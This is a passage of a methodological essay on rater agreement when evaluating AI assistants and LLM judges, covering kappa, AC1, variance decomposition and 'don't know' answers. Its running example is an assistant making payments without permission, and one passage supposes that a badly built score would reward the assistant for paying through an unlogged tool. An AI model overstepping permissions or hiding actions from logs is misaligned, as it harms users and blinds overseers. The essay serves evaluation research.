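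The low kappa is also unstable. If B had said yes to one more of the transcripts that only A flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. The same change in the first set would have moved it only from 0.88 to 0.90. Designers can get a steadier figure by adding transcripts that probably contain the behaviour, but the new kappa describes the enriched set, not ordinary use. If both raters say no to every transcript, kappa is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined.

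Rare labels may explain why kappa is sometimes lower where raters agree more often. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested whether language models invent Persian idioms. In one task, the models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning. Two native speakers labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" (a real idiom with the wrong meaning) or "hallucinated" (no such idiom). They agreed on 94.0% of Qwen3-235B's answers, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's, with a kappa of 0.84.

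Qwen3's hallucination rate in this task was about 69% in the published results. With that mix of labels, 94.0% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.87. For kappa to be as low as 0.58, one label would have to cover more than nine answers in ten. The figure may come from a different subset, or it may be a mistake.

The study's translation task is a better example. The models had to find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom, and 94% of Qwen3's answers were hallucinations. The annotators agreed on 95.85% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.584. GPT-4.1's answers were more mixed (65% correct, 10% incorrect, 25% hallucinated). The annotators agreed on fewer of these, 90.16%, but the kappa was higher, at 0.803. Both kappas are close to what the formula gives for these agreement rates and answer shares.

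A low kappa can reflect real disagreement as well as a dominant label. When GPT-4.1 judged Qwen3's translations, it agreed with the human labels 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. Hosseini and colleagues attribute low values like this to people and judges both consistently labelling the outputs as hallucinated. That can't be the whole explanation, because two raters who did so would agree far more than 59% of the time. Given these two figures, GPT-4.1 must have applied the label to only about six translations in ten. It missed many of the fake idioms, so a kappa near zero is fair here.

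A low kappa may mean that the raters are bad at spotting the behaviour, that the behaviour was rare, or both. The table of counts usually shows which, and it takes little space in a paper.

### Gwet's AC1 and the argument over cut-offs

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 that avoids the drop for rare behaviour. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no item, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. For the rare behaviour, this gives 0.095, compared with 0.905 under kappa. AC1 is 0.88 for the first set of 100 transcripts, the same as kappa, but 0.93 for the second.

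The argument for AC1 is that kappa's correction for chance agreement is unrealistic. A careful rater who answers no for 95 transcripts is not guessing on all 95, because most of them are obvious. It also seems wrong to give raters a lower agreement score because the assistant behaved well. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on the hard cases.

AC1 can be misleadingly high. Suppose A and B each flag two transcripts out of 100, and no transcript is flagged by both. AC1 is 0.96 even though they never agree that the behaviour occurred, while kappa is −0.02.

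For rare and serious behaviour, kappa seems the safer of the two, because the main purpose of rating such behaviour is to catch it when it occurs. It is better still to report agreement on yes and on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yeses, divided by the total number of yeses from both raters. It is 0.94 for the first set and 0.40 for the second, whereas agreement on no is 0.94 and 0.97, which shows that the raters have trouble agreeing on yes in the second set.

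The choice of coefficient also makes fixed cut-offs less reliable. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Researchers often apply these limits to other coefficients. In another common scheme, published in 1977, Landis and Koch called a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted their divisions were arbitrary.

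For the same answers on the 80 permission transcripts, kappa is 0.63, which fails the lower limit, and AC1 is 0.81, which passes the higher one. Allowing for sampling error, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.41 to 0.84, which contains both limits.

Researchers also use verbal labels for agreement inconsistently. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, describe a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.578 as strong. Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, describe an alpha of 0.60 as poor and retrained their raters because of it.

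Cut-offs stop people from deciding afterwards that whatever agreement they got is good enough. But a team can get the same benefit by choosing its own cut-off before the ratings come in, for a named coefficient and a particular decision. An alpha of 0.60 may be enough for comparing two assistants' average ratings over 500 transcripts, but it would be a bad basis for suspending an assistant over a single transcript.

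### What more raters can do

If raters make independent errors, averaging their ratings reduces the errors and leaves the real differences alone. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose one rater's scores for "carefulness" have a reliability of 0.27, so 27% of the variance comes from real differences in carefulness and 73% is error. Averaging the scores of three raters cuts the error variance to a third of that 73%, or 24.3%. The reliability rises to 27 / (27 + 24.3), or about 0.53.

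| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.90 |

The first few raters raise reliability a lot, but getting from 0.80 to 0.90 takes another fourteen. Improving the item is often cheaper than adding raters. If better wording raised the reliability of one rater to 0.50, four raters instead of eleven would be enough to reach 0.80.

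The formula also shows why it matters which ICC a paper reports. A team could truthfully report a reliability of 0.80 for the average of eleven raters, but anyone who used the form with one rater would get a reliability of only 0.27.

Averaging does not remove a systematic error that the raters share. If that error varies between transcripts, it makes the raters look more reliable. For example, if every rater gives extra marks to polite assistants, the raters' scores rise and fall together, and the ICC counts the effect of politeness as a real difference in carefulness. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts that adding raters will make the measurement of carefulness even more reliable.

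Shared bias is a particular danger with LLM judges, because eleven ratings from one model all reflect that model's tendencies. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a judge that compares two answers and favours whichever comes first. Its overall accuracy can look unaffected if the better answer comes first half the time, because the bias helps as often as it hurts. Showing the same pair in the opposite order exposes the bias, because the judge then picks the other answer. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise, which averaging can reduce. A preference for long answers is harder to deal with, because changing the order doesn't change an answer's length. For biases that judges share, the lab's remedy is comparing the judges' ratings with a set of trusted human ratings.

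Raters can also hold different but defensible standards. If half of them think a blocked payment counts as a breach and half don't, the average of a large group will be very stable at about 0.5, which matches no rater's judgement.

### One output or a whole system

Raters who disagree about individual outputs may still agree about which system is best. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent studied models that turn structured data, such as weather tables and hockey results, into prose. Three researchers involved in the work annotated 240 texts, 60 from each of four systems. They marked every error and put it in one of four categories.

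| What they compared | Krippendorff's alpha, all errors | "Incorrect fact" | "Misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on each token (a word or part of one) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Average number of errors for each system | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.07 |

Part of the rise from the first row to the second comes from a change in the question. Two annotators who mark "5000 mAh" and "Li-Ion 5000 mAh" as the error disagree about tokens but agree on the number of errors. The rise from the second row to the third comes mostly from averaging, since one annotator's lapses on 60 texts largely cancel out.

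The 0.90 deserves some caution, because it is easy to agree on a ranking when the systems differ widely in quality. Averaged over the five types of data, the two better systems made 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text, and the two worse ones made 1.98 and 2.56. The annotators clearly agreed about which pair was better, but the gap of 0.02 errors between the top two is too small to show much about which system was best.

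Averaging did not help with the "misleading" category. The annotators probably had different ideas of what misleads a reader and applied them consistently, although such errors were also fairly rare. A total that includes these errors can still have a high alpha because the factual errors dominate it. The alpha of 0.90 therefore does not support a claim that one system misleads readers less than another.

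Two LLM judges showed the same pattern on a larger set of 14 systems. Their error counts correlated at 0.67 for single texts and 0.96 for system averages. But correlation ignores differences in severity, which could be large. In the 48 weather reports that the humans also annotated, GPT-5.1 marked 7 passages as misleading and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a system might see a large change in the number of misleading passages caused entirely by the switch.

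High agreement at system level therefore supports the claim that one assistant oversteps more often than another, but not the claim that an assistant overstepped in a particular transcript. For the second claim, the relevant figure is agreement on single outputs.

### The same transcript or a fresh conversation

All the coefficients so far measure agreement between people who read the same transcript. Since a chatbot's behaviour varies between runs, someone who wants to know how it usually behaves also needs ratings that generalise across conversations.

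Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, measured rater agreement on their form, CAPE, which has 34 items, nearly all yes-or-no, about chatbots that offer something like therapy. To fill it in, a rater plays a fictional client, such as a depressed young man who has just broken up with his girlfriend, and works certain questions into the chat ("Are you my friend?"). Cohen's kappa was 0.81 to 0.87 when the two researchers scored the same transcripts, and 0.69 to 0.82 when they scored separate conversations with the same chatbot.

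A drop is expected, because the second comparison adds differences between conversations to differences between raters. But the ranges overlap, and they are based on two transcripts in the first case and four conversations in the second. In the later study of chatbots popular with young people, Sobowale and colleagues used a revised form with 41 items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for the same transcript and 0.67 to 0.90 for separate conversations, so agreement was higher for some separate conversations than for the same transcript.

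One reason may be that many of the items aren't about the conversation. Raters could check whether a chatbot is free, works on a phone or discloses its training data without talking to it, and the answers are the same for every conversation. In the first study, all four chatbots got full marks in every conversation for being free and working on a phone, and zero for disclosing their training data. Pooling such items into one kappa raises it, because raters get credit for agreeing that "free" is a yes and "discloses its training data" is a no.

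The chatbots were less consistent in recommending professional help, the behaviour that matters most for safety. Each chatbot had four conversations in which the "client" described severe depression. One chatbot recommended professional help in two of them, and each of the other three did so in three. A kappa for that item alone would be more informative than a kappa for the whole form, although it would need many more conversations.

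In the second study, agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.81 after the three raters had resolved their disagreements through discussion and clarified the instructions. Like the annotators in *UDHRBench*, they probably shared some understanding that was not on the form, so the company should not expect 0.81 from new raters.

Neither study can show how much of the disagreement between conversations came from the chatbots. Each rater scored their own conversation, so a difference in scores could come from the chatbot's randomness, the rater's way of chatting or the rater's judgement. If the raters had also scored each other's transcripts, the researchers could have separated judgement from the other two causes.

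### Dividing up the variance

More generally, researchers can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this step a G-study, and it calls the next step a D-study, which uses the estimates to plan how many ratings to collect.

Suppose the company wants to compare several assistants on the permission form. It gives them all the same prompts, runs each prompt more than once, and has several people rate every run. The numbers below are invented and add up to 100 for a single rating.

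| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Systems: some assistants overstep more than others | 10 |
| Prompts: some tasks tempt every assistant | 25 |
| Raters: some are stricter with every assistant | 5 |
| System and prompt: one assistant is unusually bad at one task | 20 |
| System and rater: one rater is unusually hard on one assistant | 5 |
| Runs: the same assistant varies on the same prompt | 15 |
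| Everything else, including lapses of attention | 20 |

Only the first row is what the company wants to measure. The second and third rows don't affect the ranking, because a tempting task or a strict rater lowers every assistant's score equally. The remaining rows do affect it, but each shrinks as the company collects more of the right thing. With P prompts, U runs of each prompt and R raters, the reliability of the ranking is:

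system / (system + system-and-prompt / P + system-and-rater / R + runs / (P × U) + everything else / (P × U × R))

The lab's own formula covers prompts and raters, and this one adds a term for runs. Applied to the invented numbers, it gives the following:

| Design, for each system | Ratings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run, 1 rater | 1 | 0.14 |
| 50 prompts, 1 run, 1 rater | 50 | 0.62 |
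| 50 prompts, 3 runs, 1 rater | 150 | 0.64 |
| 150 prompts, 1 run, 1 rater | 150 | 0.65 |
| 50 prompts, 1 run, 3 raters | 150 | 0.80 |
| 150 prompts, 1 run, 3 raters taking 50 prompts each | 150 | 0.83 |

The last four designs use the same number of ratings. With a single rater, tripling the prompts or the runs hardly helps, because that rater's dislike of one assistant affects all of that assistant's scores and never averages out. Adding raters reduces this effect. Splitting the prompts between raters works best, provided that each rater sees every assistant's attempt at the prompts they are given. With that design, you can't check whether the raters agree, so in practice they should all rate a shared set of transcripts.

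If the company needs an absolute score, for example to decide whether an assistant oversteps rarely enough to use at all, tempting prompts and strict raters affect the result. The reliability of the design with 50 prompts and three raters drops from 0.80 to 0.68. Statistical models that estimate each rater's severity can recover some of that loss.

Real proportions will differ from these, so a team has to estimate them in a pilot. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, for example, repeated judging and repeated runs mattered about equally. The pilot needs several runs of the same prompt, because with only one the team can't tell a weakness specific to that prompt from bad luck. It also needs several ratings of the same run, so that the team can tell an inconsistent rater from an inconsistent assistant.

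## What "don't know" answers do to the data

The permission form lets a rater answer "cannot tell", but neither A nor B did so for any of the 80 transcripts. Suppose they now rate another 20, and each gets a "cannot tell" from at least one of them. This is a don't-know answer, meaning any answer that withholds a judgement, such as "unsure" or "not applicable". An analyst has to decide how to treat these answers before calculating a rate or a kappa, and the right choice depends on what the raters meant by them.

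### Four reasons to tick the same box

| Why the rater can't answer | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript does not show it | The user writes "as I said on the phone, go ahead", but nobody recorded the call | Finding the missing record, or keeping such records in future |
| The item does not apply | The user only wanted an invoice explained, so the assistant had nothing to ask permission for | A separate answer, "does not apply" |
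| The criterion is ambiguous | The assistant schedules a payment for Friday and tells the user they can cancel it until then | A decision by the designers on whether scheduled payments count |
| The rater lacks the knowledge | The accountant doesn't know whether a command in the log moves money or only checks a balance | A rater who can read the command |

The wrong fix wastes money. Rewording the item won't recover a missing phone call, and a more expert rater won't settle how to rate the scheduled payment, because the first rater already knew exactly what the assistant had done.

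*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two of these problems. It calls a task ambiguous if the instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker intended, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". In those terms, the scheduled payment is vague, and it has no correct answer until the designers choose one. The phone call is closer to a case of missing context. The user either gave permission on the phone or didn't, so the item has a correct answer, but the rater can't see it.

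A rater may answer "don't know" when an item doesn't apply, even though they aren't in doubt. If nothing needed permission, the answer to the permission item is strictly "no", but the rater may not want to credit the assistant with restraint it never had to show. Including transcripts where an item doesn't apply also changes what the final percentage means. If 40 of 100 tasks involved an action that needed permission, and the assistant overstepped in 20 of them, it overstepped in 20% of all tasks and in 50% of the tasks where it had the chance. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a finance director who is about to give the assistant more payments to handle.

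The simplest way to separate the four reasons is to ask raters who tick "cannot tell" a follow-up question with the four reasons as options. The answers won't be perfect, since an accountant who can't read the command may well report that the transcript doesn't show what happened. A second rater could catch that mistake.

Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, repeats Krosnick and Fabrigar's list of five explanations for "don't know" answers other than lack of knowledge. They include failing to understand the question, being unsure what the points on the scale mean, and wanting to save effort, which few raters will admit by ticking a box.

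### One hundred transcripts, four kappas

These are A's and B's answers to the permission item after all 100 transcripts:

| | B: yes | B: no | B: cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| A: no | 4 | 58 | 8 | 70 |
| A: cannot tell | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 68 | 14 | 100 |

An analyst could treat "cannot tell" in at least four ways, and each gives a different Cohen's kappa:

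| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Transcripts used | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as its own category | 100 | 74% | 0.45 |
| Drop every pair that contains it | 80 | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Count it as "no" | 100 | 86% | 0.55 |
| Count it as "yes" | 100 | 78% | 0.49 |

The lowest figure, 0.45, includes agreement on when to answer "cannot tell", which was poor. At least one rater gave that answer for 20 transcripts, but both gave it for only four of them. This kappa also penalises "no" against "cannot tell" as heavily as "no" against "yes". A weighted kappa that halves the penalty for "no" against "cannot tell" is 0.51. Halving it is reasonable if "cannot tell" means that the case falls somewhere between yes and no, but hard to justify if it means that part of the log is missing.

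The kappa is still 0.63, because dropping the 20 pairs leaves the original 80 transcripts. Entering each "cannot tell" as a blank and switching to Krippendorff's alpha doesn't avoid the problem. Software described as handling missing data often just drops it, and here alpha would leave out all 20 transcripts because none would have two ratings left to compare. Alpha would therefore also be 0.63.

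Counting "cannot tell" as "no" changes the question to whether the rater saw a breach. Counting it as "yes" changes the question to whether the rater was unable to rule one out. Either policy could be sensible. Counting it as "no" suits a company that won't blame the assistant without evidence, and counting it as "yes" suits one that wants proof before giving the assistant access to the bank account. The company should choose before anyone has seen the four kappas, because otherwise somebody will be tempted to choose a policy because it gives a kappa of 0.63.

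The same choices affect the estimated rate of the behaviour. Rater A saw a breach in 20 of the 100 transcripts and couldn't judge another 10, so A's rate lies between 20% and 30%. Rater B's lies between 18% and 32%. Dropping each rater's don't-know answers gives rates of 22.2% for A (20 of 90) and 20.9% for B (18 of 86), which look more precise than they are. The ranges are separate from sampling error, so collecting more transcripts won't narrow them if the share of "cannot tell" answers stays the same.

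### When dropping the answers biases the result

Dropping don't-know answers leaves the estimated rate of a behaviour unbiased if the dropped transcripts contain it about as often as the others. That could be true if raters answered "don't know" because a disk failure had destroyed a random tenth of the logs. But whether a rater can judge a transcript usually depends partly on what happened in it.

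Suppose an assistant oversteps in 30 of 100 tasks, and the log shows every breach. After an update, the assistant makes some payments through a tool that keeps no log, which hides 20 of those 30 breaches. Raters now find 10 breaches, 70 clean transcripts and 20 transcripts they can't judge. If the company drops those 20, the measured breach rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The assistant behaves as badly as before, but its measured rate has fallen by more than half. A developer who trained the assistant on that score would reward it for using the unlogged tool. The breach rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 20 unjudged transcripts contains a breach, to 30%, if all of them do. This range contains the true rate, so the company should report it along with the number of don't-know answers for each system.

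Dropping don't-know answers also tends to make agreement look better, because it removes the transcripts on which raters would have struggled most. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) found lower agreement where annotators were uncertain, in their paper on *VeriTrail*, a method for detecting claims that a model's source material doesn't support. A rater can exploit this. If A had answered "cannot tell" for the ten transcripts on which A and B gave opposite yes/no answers, the two would have agreed on all 70 that remained, with a kappa of 1, though A would have been no better at rating.

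One check is to see how the other rater answered. B gave a yes or no for six of the transcripts that A couldn't judge, and said yes to two of them (33%), compared with 16 of the 80 that both could judge (20%). A judged ten that B couldn't, and said yes to two of them (20%), compared with 18 of the 80 (22.5%). These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but in a study with thousands of transcripts the comparison could show that the dropped cases are different. The check doesn't help when the evidence is missing for everyone, as with the phone call. The company would then have to recover the evidence for a random sample of the unclear transcripts, because a sample of the easiest ones to recover could also be biased.

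A few don't-know answers may not need this treatment. The benchmark *CyberDualEval*, for example, sets aside 24 of 1,290 cases. Whatever the right answers were, leaving out those cases can't shift a rate by more than 1.9 percentage points. A shift of that size wouldn't matter much in a comparison between 20% and 40%, but it could undermine a claim that a behaviour occurs in only 1% of cases.

### Does the option encourage laziness?

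A designer might remove the "don't know" option to avoid these problems, but pollsters have argued since at least the 1970s about whether that is a good idea.

The best-known case for removing the "no opinion" option is *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002), which analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The concern was satisficing, which means giving an answer good enough to get past the question without doing the mental work. People with the least education and those who put little effort into the survey were the most likely to choose "no opinion". It was also more common on later questions and among people who answered secretly instead of aloud.

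Krosnick and colleagues found that removing the "don't know" option made people's answers no less consistent over time and no less responsive to a change in the question. If the option mainly filtered out people with no real opinion, removing it should have added noise to the data. The researchers concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may lose some meaningful opinions.

Many survey organisations leave out the "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested whether this still makes sense for online surveys. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered "don't know" to a random half. Everyone could skip a question. Of the 19,240 questions put to each group, people without the option skipped 10, while people with it skipped or answered "don't know" to 2,868 (15%). On the estate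 tax, 38.5% of those offered "don't know" chose it. Participants later saw three of the questions again in the other format, and one wrote that their second answer on the estate tax should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

Offering a "don't know" option shifted the overall balance of opinion by an average of one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The option mattered more among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right. Without it, they split about evenly on the estate tax, but with it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. People with no opinion seem to have chosen at random when they couldn't say "don't know". However, three of the eight questions didn't show this pattern, and on some of the others the effect could have been chance.

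Elkjær and Wlezien also found that people offered a "don't know" option were surer of the opinions they did give, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. They take this as a sign that people who answer "don't know" often really don't know. The evidence seems weaker than that, because average confidence rises if the least confident people choose "don't know", whether they know nothing or can't be bothered to think.

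The concern about effort probably also applies to people paid to rate transcripts. A rater paid per transcript earns more by reading less, and "cannot tell" is the quickest answer if "yes" and "no" require a citation and it doesn't. Raters may also answer hundreds of items in a sitting, and Krosnick and colleagues found that the "don't know" option became more appealing as a survey went on. Like survey respondents, raters probably almost never skip questions, so letting them leave an item blank is a poor substitute for a "cannot tell" box.

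The finding about education is less relevant because the company chooses and trains its raters. An expert may even have more reasons to doubt, having seen more ways a payment can go wrong.

The claim that removing the "don't know" option does no harm is the riskiest one to apply to AI rating forms. An opinion poll measures what people think, and consistent answers are some evidence that they think it. A question about a transcript usually has a correct answer, and a rater can give the same wrong one twice by misreading the log the same way. Guessing also does much more harm when the behaviour is rare. Random guesses pull a percentage towards 50%, and average support for the eight policies without the option was 67.3%, which is already fairly close. Suppose an assistant oversteps in 5% of transcripts and raters toss a coin on 15% of them. The measured rate is then 11.75%, more than twice the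 true one. If raters always guess "no" on those transcripts, the measured rate is 4.25%, which is closer to the true rate but leaves out some real breaches.

Removing "don't know" may also send more unsure raters to the middle of the scale. Wetzelhütter randomly gave 1,282 students at an Austrian university one of four versions of a survey with 20 items about how satisfied they were with student participation. When the scale had a middle point but no "don't know", students chose the middle for an average of 7.1 items, compared with 4.0 when "don't know" was available. Adding a middle point to a scale that already had "don't know" barely changed how often students chose "don't know" (6.4 items without the middle point, 6.1 with it). Many of the middle answers therefore seem to have come from students with no view. Only 7.3% of the invited students finished the survey, so the averages may not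 hold for other groups, but the random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. On a rating form, "partial" could similarly end up covering both partial breaches and cases where the rater was unsure.

The better solution is to keep the "cannot tell" box but make ticking it as much work as giving any other answer, by requiring raters to give a reason and cite the point where the evidence runs out. The company can also plant test transcripts. It can remove the evidence from some, so that "cannot tell" is correct, and leave it deep in a long log in others, so that a rater who looks can find a definite answer. Raters who answer yes or no to the first group are guessing, and those who answer "cannot tell" to the second may be skimming. Pollsters can't run this check because they have no independent record of what their respondents think.

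### Picking one answer when two are reasonable

A rater may be certain that the assistant scheduled a payment for Friday and still think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to a question on the form. Most forms use forced choice, meaning the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to collect the rater's response set, which is every option they consider reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what forced choice does when developers use human ratings to decide which LLM judge to trust. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out a model of how a rater arrives at an answer. Each rater has a stable response set, the options they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. A lapse of attention may add or remove an option.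 The rater then picks one option from what is left. For a whole group of raters, this gives:

forced-choice answers = F × (E × stable response sets)

E contains the probability that a lapse turns one response set into another. F contains the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option.

Suppose many people rate the scheduled payment and nobody's attention lapses. 30% accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", and 50% accept both. An LLM judge that rates the same transcript many times gives exactly the same mix of response sets. But when forced to choose, the people who accept both pick "yes" a fifth of the time, while the judge does so four fifths of the time:

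- People: 30% + (50% × 0.2) = 40% "yes"
- Judge: 30% + (50% × 0.8) = 70% "yes"

The people's majority label is "no" and the judge's is "yes", so a standard comparison counts the judge as wrong. Yet the judge and the people accept the same answers and differ only in how they break ties.

Forced-choice agreement can also favour a worse judge. Suppose a second judge accepts only "yes" in 40% of its runs and only "no" in the other 60%. Its forced-choice answers match the people's exactly, so a company that chose its judge by forced-choice agreement would pick it over the first. But 80% of the people consider "yes" reasonable, while this judge accepts it in only 40% of its runs. If the company blocks an action whenever at least half of the raters think it could reasonably be called a breach, the people and the first judge would block the payment and the second judge would allow it.

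Forced-choice data alone can't reveal this problem, because infinitely many mixtures of response sets would give 40% "yes".

In the newest version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues report experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges chosen by standard forced-choice methods performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

The earlier version, with eight models, describes the procedure. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency, and each model rated every output ten times in each format. For each measure of agreement with people, Guerdan and colleagues took the top-ranked judge and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. On one fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on a forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased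 estimate of how many outputs were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. These models are old now, but newer ones could also break ties differently from people.

The main weakness is that the datasets contained only people's forced-choice answers, not their response sets. Guerdan and colleagues instead assumed various probabilities that a person who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured in the models (0.1 to 0.53 for fluency). When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The experiments therefore show how much damage would follow if people broke ties in certain ways, but not whether people do break them that way. Their model of how people rate also assumes that everyone with the same response set has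 the same odds of picking each option, which is doubtful because a strict rater would presumably call more of the borderline cases breaches.

The easiest remedy in the paper is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Forced choice then loses no information. On the permission form, "maybe" would need a separate box from "cannot tell", because a rater who chooses "maybe" has seen all the evidence, while one who chooses "cannot tell" may not have. When an item can't have a "maybe" option, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable, although this takes more effort. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both formats for a small sample and use it to estimate how raters break ties. In the experiments, estimates from 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing the exact tie-breaking odds.

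It would be better still if the designers decided whether scheduled payments count. Response sets are more useful for items like "Was the tone appropriate?", where a ruling would only impose one designer's taste.

### When the judge is a language model

An LLM judge can also abstain if the form includes that option. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges rated 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks that already had human ratings. For yes-or-no criteria, the options given to the LLM judges included "cannot assess". For criteria with ordered levels, the extra option was "Cannot assess / not applicable", which combines at least two of the four meanings, since an abstention could mean that the judge had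 too little to go on or that the criterion was irrelevant.

Rao and Callison-Burch exclude abstentions and calls that returned no usable verdict from their accuracy figures, so a judge could raise its accuracy by abstaining on hard pairs. When they compare two judges directly, they use only the pairs that both scored, which prevents either judge from gaining an advantage by skipping pairs that the other got wrong. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out every pair on which either judge abstained.

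The decision models were also asked for an expected level on the scale, with no option to abstain. For a decision model called Jev, this was significantly more accurate than the version that allowed abstention on four of the seven sets with ordered levels, and never significantly less accurate. For another, Perplexity's Decider, it was significantly more accurate on two sets and significantly less accurate on two. These results don't show whether an abstention option helps, because the two versions also calculate their answers differently.

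Offering a "don't know" option doesn't guarantee that a language model acting as a rater will use it when it should. The model that annotated Davide and Collovà's answers never used two of its five labels. Planted transcripts with the evidence removed would test whether a model uses the option, as they do for human raters, and would cost much less than testing people.

Another approach is to treat low confidence as a don't-know answer and pass the case to a second judge. This is meant for a rater who lacks the knowledge, and it only works if the second judge knows something the first doesn't. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on six of the seven sets with ordered levels, both decision models tended to be less confident when they were wrong, so confidence is somewhat useful for deciding which cases to pass on. But the LLM judges made many of the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors,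 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to one of the faster, cheaper LLM judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

Some of these "errors" may not be the judges' fault. On six of the seven sets with ordered levels, Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the people may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the criterion was ambiguous, but a judge that saw only the written version had no reason to answer "cannot assess".

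## Why raters disagree

Raters A and B gave opposite answers to the permission item on ten of the 80 transcripts that both could judge. The company could have them discuss these ten and agree on an answer for each, but they may still disagree on the next batch, depending on why they disagreed on this one.

Rater A may have carelessly missed the one line in a long log where the user gave permission. The item may be unclear, so that A counts scheduled payments and rater B doesn't. Evidence may be missing, such as an unrecorded phone call, and each rater guessed differently. Or both may agree that paying more than the approved amount is a breach but apply that standard with different strictness, so that only A marks an overpayment of 20p.

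Finally, raters can disagree because they have different standards. Suppose the user allowed any payment under £500, and the assistant split a £900 bill into two payments of £450. Rater A thinks permission covers whatever the words allow, while rater B thinks it covers only what the user evidently wanted, so rereading the log won't change either rater's mind.

| Cause | Pattern in the ratings | Test |
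|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scattered disagreements, often in long transcripts or late in a session | Give the rater some transcripts twice and compare the answers |
| Unclear item | Disagreements pile up on one item or one kind of case, and each rater is consistent | Reword or split the item and try it on new transcripts |
| Missing evidence | Disagreements cluster where the transcript depends on something outside it | Give the same raters the missing context |
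| Different strictness | One rater marks lower almost everywhere, but the raters rank the transcripts similarly | Compare the raters' means and their rankings |
| Different standards | Steady disagreement on certain content, even after rewording and added context | Interview the raters, then check whether their stated rules predict their next ratings |

The ten transcripts provide a little evidence that A is not simply stricter than B, meaning quicker to call something a breach. If A were, A alone should have seen a breach in nearly all ten, but A alone saw one in six and B alone in four.

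### Telling the causes apart

Carelessness should be tested first, because a rater who isn't reading will spoil the other tests too. Raters should score the same transcripts twice, a week or two apart, without being warned about the repeats. If rater A's answers match A's own earlier answers no better than they match rater B's, there is little point in asking about A's principles. Consistent answers rule out only random lapses, though, because a rater who never opens the tool results will make the same mistakes both times.

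Cases with a known answer can reveal that kind of error. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The prompt for each simulated user specified a level of suicide risk, so the researchers could check how often the clinicians' risk ratings matched it. Wording could still cause mismatches, because the highest level was "Immediate" in the prompts and "Imminent" on the clinicians' form.

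*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined where physicians disagreed on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information that could have settled the matter was missing. Cases that were ambiguous in themselves showed no such effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). This is encouraging because designers can often supply missing information. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, most of which remained unexplained. The finding is also only an association. A direct test would be to give the same physicians the missing facts and have them rate again.

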